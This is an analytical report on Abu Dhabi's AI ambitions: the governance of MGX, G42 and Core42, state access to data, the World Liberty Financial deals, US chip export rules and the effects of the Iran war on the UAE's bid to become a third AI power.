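No public record appears to show MGX financing Core42 directly. Core42 is not among the six Fund I holdings named above, but that list omits eight companies, and Core42 could be one of them. The clearest link is indirect, through MGX's investment in Khazna. G42 is a founding partner of MGX and owns Core42, so it could also spend profits from MGX on Core42, but there is no public evidence that it has.

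### The case for concentrated authority

Abu Dhabi has moved quickly. The ruler created the AI council, which announced MGX seven weeks later. A little over two years after that, MGX closed one of the world's largest AI funds. A government that needed parliamentary approval for each step would probably have taken longer.

Coordination may matter even more, because a data centre needs land, electricity, chips and customers at about the same time. If one is late, the others sit idle at great expense. The council includes the head of the finance department, the heads of Mubadala and G42, and the official in charge of digital government. If the chips for a new site were delayed, they could in principle agree at one meeting to postpone both the spending and the move of the government's systems.

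Supporters also point to patient capital, meaning money from owners who can wait many years for a return. A sovereign fund with oil wealth behind it can wait that long, but Fund I is less able to because its investors include pension funds, which must pay pensions. In October 2026 MGX's board discussed using some existing investments to return cash to investors early, Al Bayan reported. This is normal for a fund manager, but it means MGX has to consider investors who have no particular interest in the UAE's AI strategy.

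The main objection is that the same few people set policy, finance companies and run them. Suppose Core42 and e& were competing for a government cloud contract. The chairman of Core42's parent would lead the council that sets AI priorities, and the chairman of e& would sit on it. A foreign or smaller local bidder would have no one on the council. The council might still treat every bidder fairly, but a losing company would have little way of knowing.

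Checks on the council are weak. Abushibs, whose authority audits federal bodies, joined it in October 2025. He may bring more scrutiny, but he now shares responsibility for decisions that an auditor might later have to question. The Federal National Council, the UAE's nearest equivalent to a parliament, is advisory, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members. Some outsiders have leverage, including Microsoft through its seat on G42's board, HSBC through its loan terms and the US government through its export rules. But they use it to protect their own interests, not those of people such as the Abu Dhabi patients whose records are on Core42's machines.

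### State access to data

The UAE's main data protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, gives people rights to see, correct and in some cases delete the personal data that companies hold about them. It does not apply to government data, government bodies that control or process personal data, or personal data held by security and judicial authorities. It also excludes health and banking data that have their own legislation, and companies in free zones that have their own data protection laws.

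These exemptions cover much of Core42's public-sector work. The data protection law would generally apply to customer addresses that a shop stored on Core42's cloud, but not to a ministry's welfare files, even though those would probably be more sensitive. Secrecy and cybercrime laws still apply, and a contract can limit what Core42's staff may do. But a resident cannot use the data protection law to find out whether or why a security agency has looked at a file.

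European law also leaves national security largely to governments, but its general data protection rules cover ordinary public bodies, such as tax offices and public hospitals, which independent regulators can investigate. The UAE's broad exemption for government bodies removes that check where the state holds the most data.

Sheikh Tahnoon's roles make the gap more serious, because he is responsible for national security and also chairs the group that owns the cloud. There appears to be no public evidence that the state reads customers' data through Core42, but outsiders could not easily tell if it did. For now, customers' best protection is to keep their encryption keys away from Core42, though a government department could still choose to share its files with a security agency.

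### World Liberty Financial

Sheikh Tahnoon's investments have also caused controversy in the United States. Press reports have described two deals connecting the UAE to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the families of Donald Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff helped launch in 2024.

MGX made one of them. In March 2025 it announced a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and said it would pay in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. That May, World Liberty's co-founder Zach Witkoff, Steve Witkoff's son, said the payment would use his company's stablecoin, USD1. A stablecoin issuer takes in dollars, invests them in safe assets and usually keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion held for a year would earn about $80 million.

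The Wall Street Journal revealed the other deal in January 2026. It reported that an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump, the president's son, signed the agreement, and $187 million of the first payment was due to go to Trump family companies.

World Liberty confirmed the investment but denied any link to chips, and said neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had been involved. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

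Sheikh Tahnoon's side agreed to buy the stake in January 2025, he discussed AI with Trump in Washington in March, and in May the administration agreed in principle to give the UAE far more access to advanced American chips. Whether these events were part of a bargain has not been established. When The New York Times investigated the stablecoin and chip deals in September 2025, it reported no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The administration had other reasons to approve the chips, including sales for American companies, Emirati investment and keeping China out of the Gulf's data centres.

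Democrats in Congress have called for investigations. The conflict of interest exists even if there was no bargain, because a company Sheikh Tahnoon backed was paying the president's family while the sheikh was seeking chips from the president's government.

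## The attempt to become a third AI power and its reliance on the United States

The UAE offers Washington money, cheap energy and political loyalty, and wants American chips in return. It hopes to use the chips to sell AI services abroad, much as it has sold oil. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, describes this as a chance to export intelligence rather than energy, according to Abigael's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026). If the plan succeeded completely, the country would become a third AI pole, a centre of power alongside the United States and China that can set terms for others.

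### Who speaks of a third pole

Commentators talk about a third AI power more than Emirati leaders do. Shaping Tomorrow's *Compute as Statecraft* (2026) uses the phrase "third pole" for the AI deals between the Gulf and India. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that an executive in Saudi Arabia called the Gulf as a whole, not just the UAE, a "third epicenter" of AI.

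Emirati officials talk more about their partnership with Washington. Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador to the United States, said in May 2026 that the UAE was neither hedging nor diversifying, according to Essaid's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026). A government that wanted to set terms for others would not normally announce that it had given up its alternatives.

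The UAE's practical aim is narrower than the label "third AI power" suggests. Plagmeijer explains in *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* that the country wants to build the infrastructure AI runs on, not to match the most advanced American models or chips. In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati writer similarly argues that the UAE wants to be the place where its whole region rents computing. He also calls this the "most likely to fail" of all the bets the country has made.

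### G42's break with China

G42 used to buy servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that the US government has blacklisted. In December 2023 Peng Xiao said G42 would phase out those purchases, Fortune (2023) reported. G42 also reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese companies. But Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, took over G42's China fund, according to *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026). The investments may therefore have stayed under his oversight.

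The break cleared the way for Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in April 2024. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft said a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal, which also let Microsoft audit how G42 used its technology. The US government required G42 to cut ties with Chinese engineers as well as Chinese companies. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned that the American agency responsible for enforcing such conditions lacked staff and money. Fortune (2025) reported a year after the deal that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would separate from China completely.

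G42's promises did not cover the whole country. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still had operations in the UAE when the United States relaxed its chip rules in 2025, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. In April 2026 Sheikh Khaled, the crown prince and vice-chairman of the AI council, went to Beijing to meet President Xi Jinping. Al Otaiba's remark about not hedging is therefore a fair description of G42's chip purchases but not of Emirati foreign policy.

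### The campus and its first chips

In May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE and the United States agreed a framework for cooperation on AI and announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, with more than 80 times the capacity of Core42's expanded site in Buffalo. The first large project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt facility that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

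The partnership allowed for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, TNW reported, but G42 waited until November 2025 for permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced the approval, which depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The first batch, of undisclosed size, arrived in May 2026, a year after the framework.

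Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring Stargate's first 200 megawatts online. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, updated after the May delivery, promises 500 megawatts on the wider campus during 2026. There appears to be no public confirmation that either target has been met. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips fill about 100 megawatts. At that rate, the November approval covered only half of the first stage, and all of Stargate UAE would need around 350,000 chips.

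### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls chip exports, moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries that includes many American allies. BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, which the move would otherwise have lifted for almost every buyer in the UAE, and exempted only the organisations listed in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list.

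| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving it | Not applicable |
| Other state-owned companies and government contractors | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

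After 6 April, Microsoft could keep adding chips to its UAE data centres while Core42 might have to wait for a licence. Core42's Azure-based cloud would therefore have a more secure supply of chips than Signature Private Cloud, although it gives customers less control.

Working for the government would not solve the problem, because the approval for government agencies does not cover their contractors. A ministry could import chips, but if it asked Core42 to run them, the exporter would have to consider whether Core42 was an end user. It is also unclear from the rule whether "government agencies of the UAE" includes those of a single emirate. This matters to Core42 because its largest known government contract is with Abu Dhabi.

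According to the introduction, G42 and Core42 must apply for fresh approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. But a note to the list ends their approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and makes no exception for a company that has become American. They would be wise to get written confirmation whether or not they become U.S. companies. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide on a new application, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the applicant, so Core42 would have to apply by about 2 March 2027 to be sure of an answer in time.

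If the approval lapsed, Core42 could still apply for licences to import chips, but it could face long delays. Under the old system, G42 waited about six months after the May 2025 framework for an approval and about six more for the first delivery.

The rule does not mention chips that Core42 has already installed. It does not require the company to return them or switch them off, so Core42 could presumably keep using them. But the licence requirement also applies to transfers within the UAE, which could make it harder to move chips to another company. It is even less clear whether Core42 could get repairs and updates, because American export controls also cover some software and technology.

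### Making G42 American

The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define what it means to "become U.S. companies". It could mean registering in the United States, moving the headquarters there or having mostly American owners. According to Just Security, Emirati officials reportedly promised the last of these.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). On 4 September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. TNW's account of that report also mentions a possible new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment on the talks and had made no final decision. No decision appears to have been made public by early December, four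 months before the deadline.

Abu Dhabi would give up the least by creating a new American holding company under Emirati control, but BIS might not accept that arrangement. A majority sale to American shareholders would be more likely to satisfy BIS, but those shareholders would then normally be able to choose the board of the company that runs much of Abu Dhabi's government cloud. Core42 might not need its own buyer, since BIS's approval of an American AI company also covers its subsidiaries.

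BIS wrote this rule without public consultation and could change it the same way, whoever owned G42. TNW is therefore too optimistic when it argues that American ownership is attractive because it would not need renewing. The politics could change too. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee count chip access among at least ten policy decisions that benefited the UAE after the World Liberty Financial investment.

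### Whether China could use the chips

Critics worry that smugglers could send the chips on to China, that Chinese companies could rent them remotely, and that hackers could steal the AI models running on them. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported the fear that the UAE's computing power could end up rented to Beijing.

Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). He said Core42 had built its security and compliance measures with help from the US government and Microsoft and would not relax them. He also called the protection against diversion, both physical and digital, a "gold standard" (Sun Media, *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全*, 2026).

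His reply is strongest on smuggling, which is a real risk. A source told Reuters in 2025 that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. But inspectors can count the chips in a guarded data centre, and G42 has a lot to lose if any go missing.

Remote access is harder to police because a Chinese company can train a model on a chip without owning it. G42 has agreed to build a monitoring system that lets American officials check whether anyone is using its UAE clusters in breach of export rules. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February that the system was "unprecedented". But the limits on Chinese remote access came from the old export licences, according to Just Security, and do not apply to chips that G42 imports without a licence. Officials might see a Chinese customer on the system and find that no rule forbids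 it. Other American controls on prohibited users and uses still apply, but part of the protection now depends on G42 keeping its promises.

The best outside evidence on theft comes from researchers who toured a G42 data centre for CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. G42 and Microsoft told them that the centre's security matched typical American commercial standards, and the researchers found nothing to contradict this. They questioned whether such standards, in the UAE or the United States, would stop a determined foreign government. "Gold standard" therefore seems a generous description, although many American data centres would have the same weakness.

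### How the UAE measures up

The UAE has no domestic source of advanced chips. For the campus, G42 has looked beyond Nvidia to Core42's other American suppliers, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and returned less than two weeks later, NPR reported. On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. If Congress responded with tighter export checks, they would probably cover AMD's chips too.

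The UAE does better at developing AI models than most countries its size. The Technology Innovation Institute develops the Falcon models, Inception has Jais, and MBZUAI released K2 Think, an open-source reasoning model, in September 2025. In early 2026, Counterpoint Research ranked the Middle East first globally for "sovereign" language models, with the UAE leading the region, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*. But the index compares efforts to build national models, so a high rank doesn't mean a country has the most capable ones. MBZUAI also built the first version of K2 Think on a foreign model, from Alibaba.

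Only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites. Ray and colleagues, whose study Google supported, noted that the UAE ranked 22nd of 24 countries for concentration of AI talent. They gave it 17.5 points out of 25 for overall AI readiness, which makes it an "advanced" AI power, below the "frontier" category that starts at 21.

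Capital and energy are the UAE's main strengths. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and MGX's first fund raised $49 billion. Before the war with Iran, developers in the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than in the United States. Money and electricity give the country bargaining power, but American companies can find both elsewhere.

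G42's most substantial recent deal is in India, where it agreed in February 2026 to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer with MBZUAI and Cerebras, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The UAE also hopes to sell AI to Africa and other developing regions, Hussain reported in *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech ‘bridge’*. At home, the most likely large tenants for the campus are American. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were all in talks in September 2025, though none had signed. Their rent would bring in welcome revenue, but computing power that they controlled would do little to make the UAE an independent AI power.

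Demand for sovereign AI is growing. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. CNAS (2026) found earlier in the year that many governments want these systems partly because they fear that Washington will change its rules or restrict access. But a service from Abu Dhabi that runs on American chips does not remove that risk.

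### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded with thousands of missile and drone strikes on the UAE, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain that went down in March were still offline in August. Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening the Stargate campus. Just Security reported that satellite images suggested construction there was continuing, though probably more slowly.

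The war could wipe out the UAE's cost advantage. A Just Security analysis assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost. Under these fairly mild assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. A company could accept lower returns to be near its customers, but it would have less reason to base a global service in the UAE.

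*Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) is more optimistic. The war has made the data centres harder to insure, but it has also helped the UAE politically. BIS cited the UAE's support during the American campaign against Iran when it eased the export rules for AI chips, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) linked the decision to the country's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy.

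### Dependence or managed interdependence

It would be unfair to expect the UAE to produce every layer of AI itself. Brookings (2026) concludes that controlling every layer, from minerals to models, is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country uses alliances and partnerships to reduce the risks of relying on others. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that middle powers should keep valuable partners but need enough capacity of their own to be able to choose between them.

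The UAE and the United States depend on each other. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that American technology companies rely on Gulf energy and capital, while Gulf states rely on American technology. If the United States cut off the UAE, it would lose sales and investment and anger a partner in the war with Iran.

But the United States could do more harm to the UAE than the UAE could do in return. The US government could stop new chip exports within weeks, and the UAE has no comparable supplier. Buying Chinese chips, the obvious alternative, would put the American partnership at risk. The UAE could hold back investment, but much of its money is already in American companies whose value it wants to protect. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes American permission as a precondition for G42's progress. That fits the July 2026 rule, which gives eight American companies open-ended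 access to chips in the UAE but limits the country's own AI champion to nine months of access.

The UAE can reduce the risk of relying on the United States. It can develop open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, and MGX's data-centre project with Mistral in France gives it a partner outside the United States and China. It could also press Washington for written guarantees on repairs, updates and replacement parts for the chips it already has. These would protect public services from a sudden change in American policy, though they would not make the UAE a third AI power.
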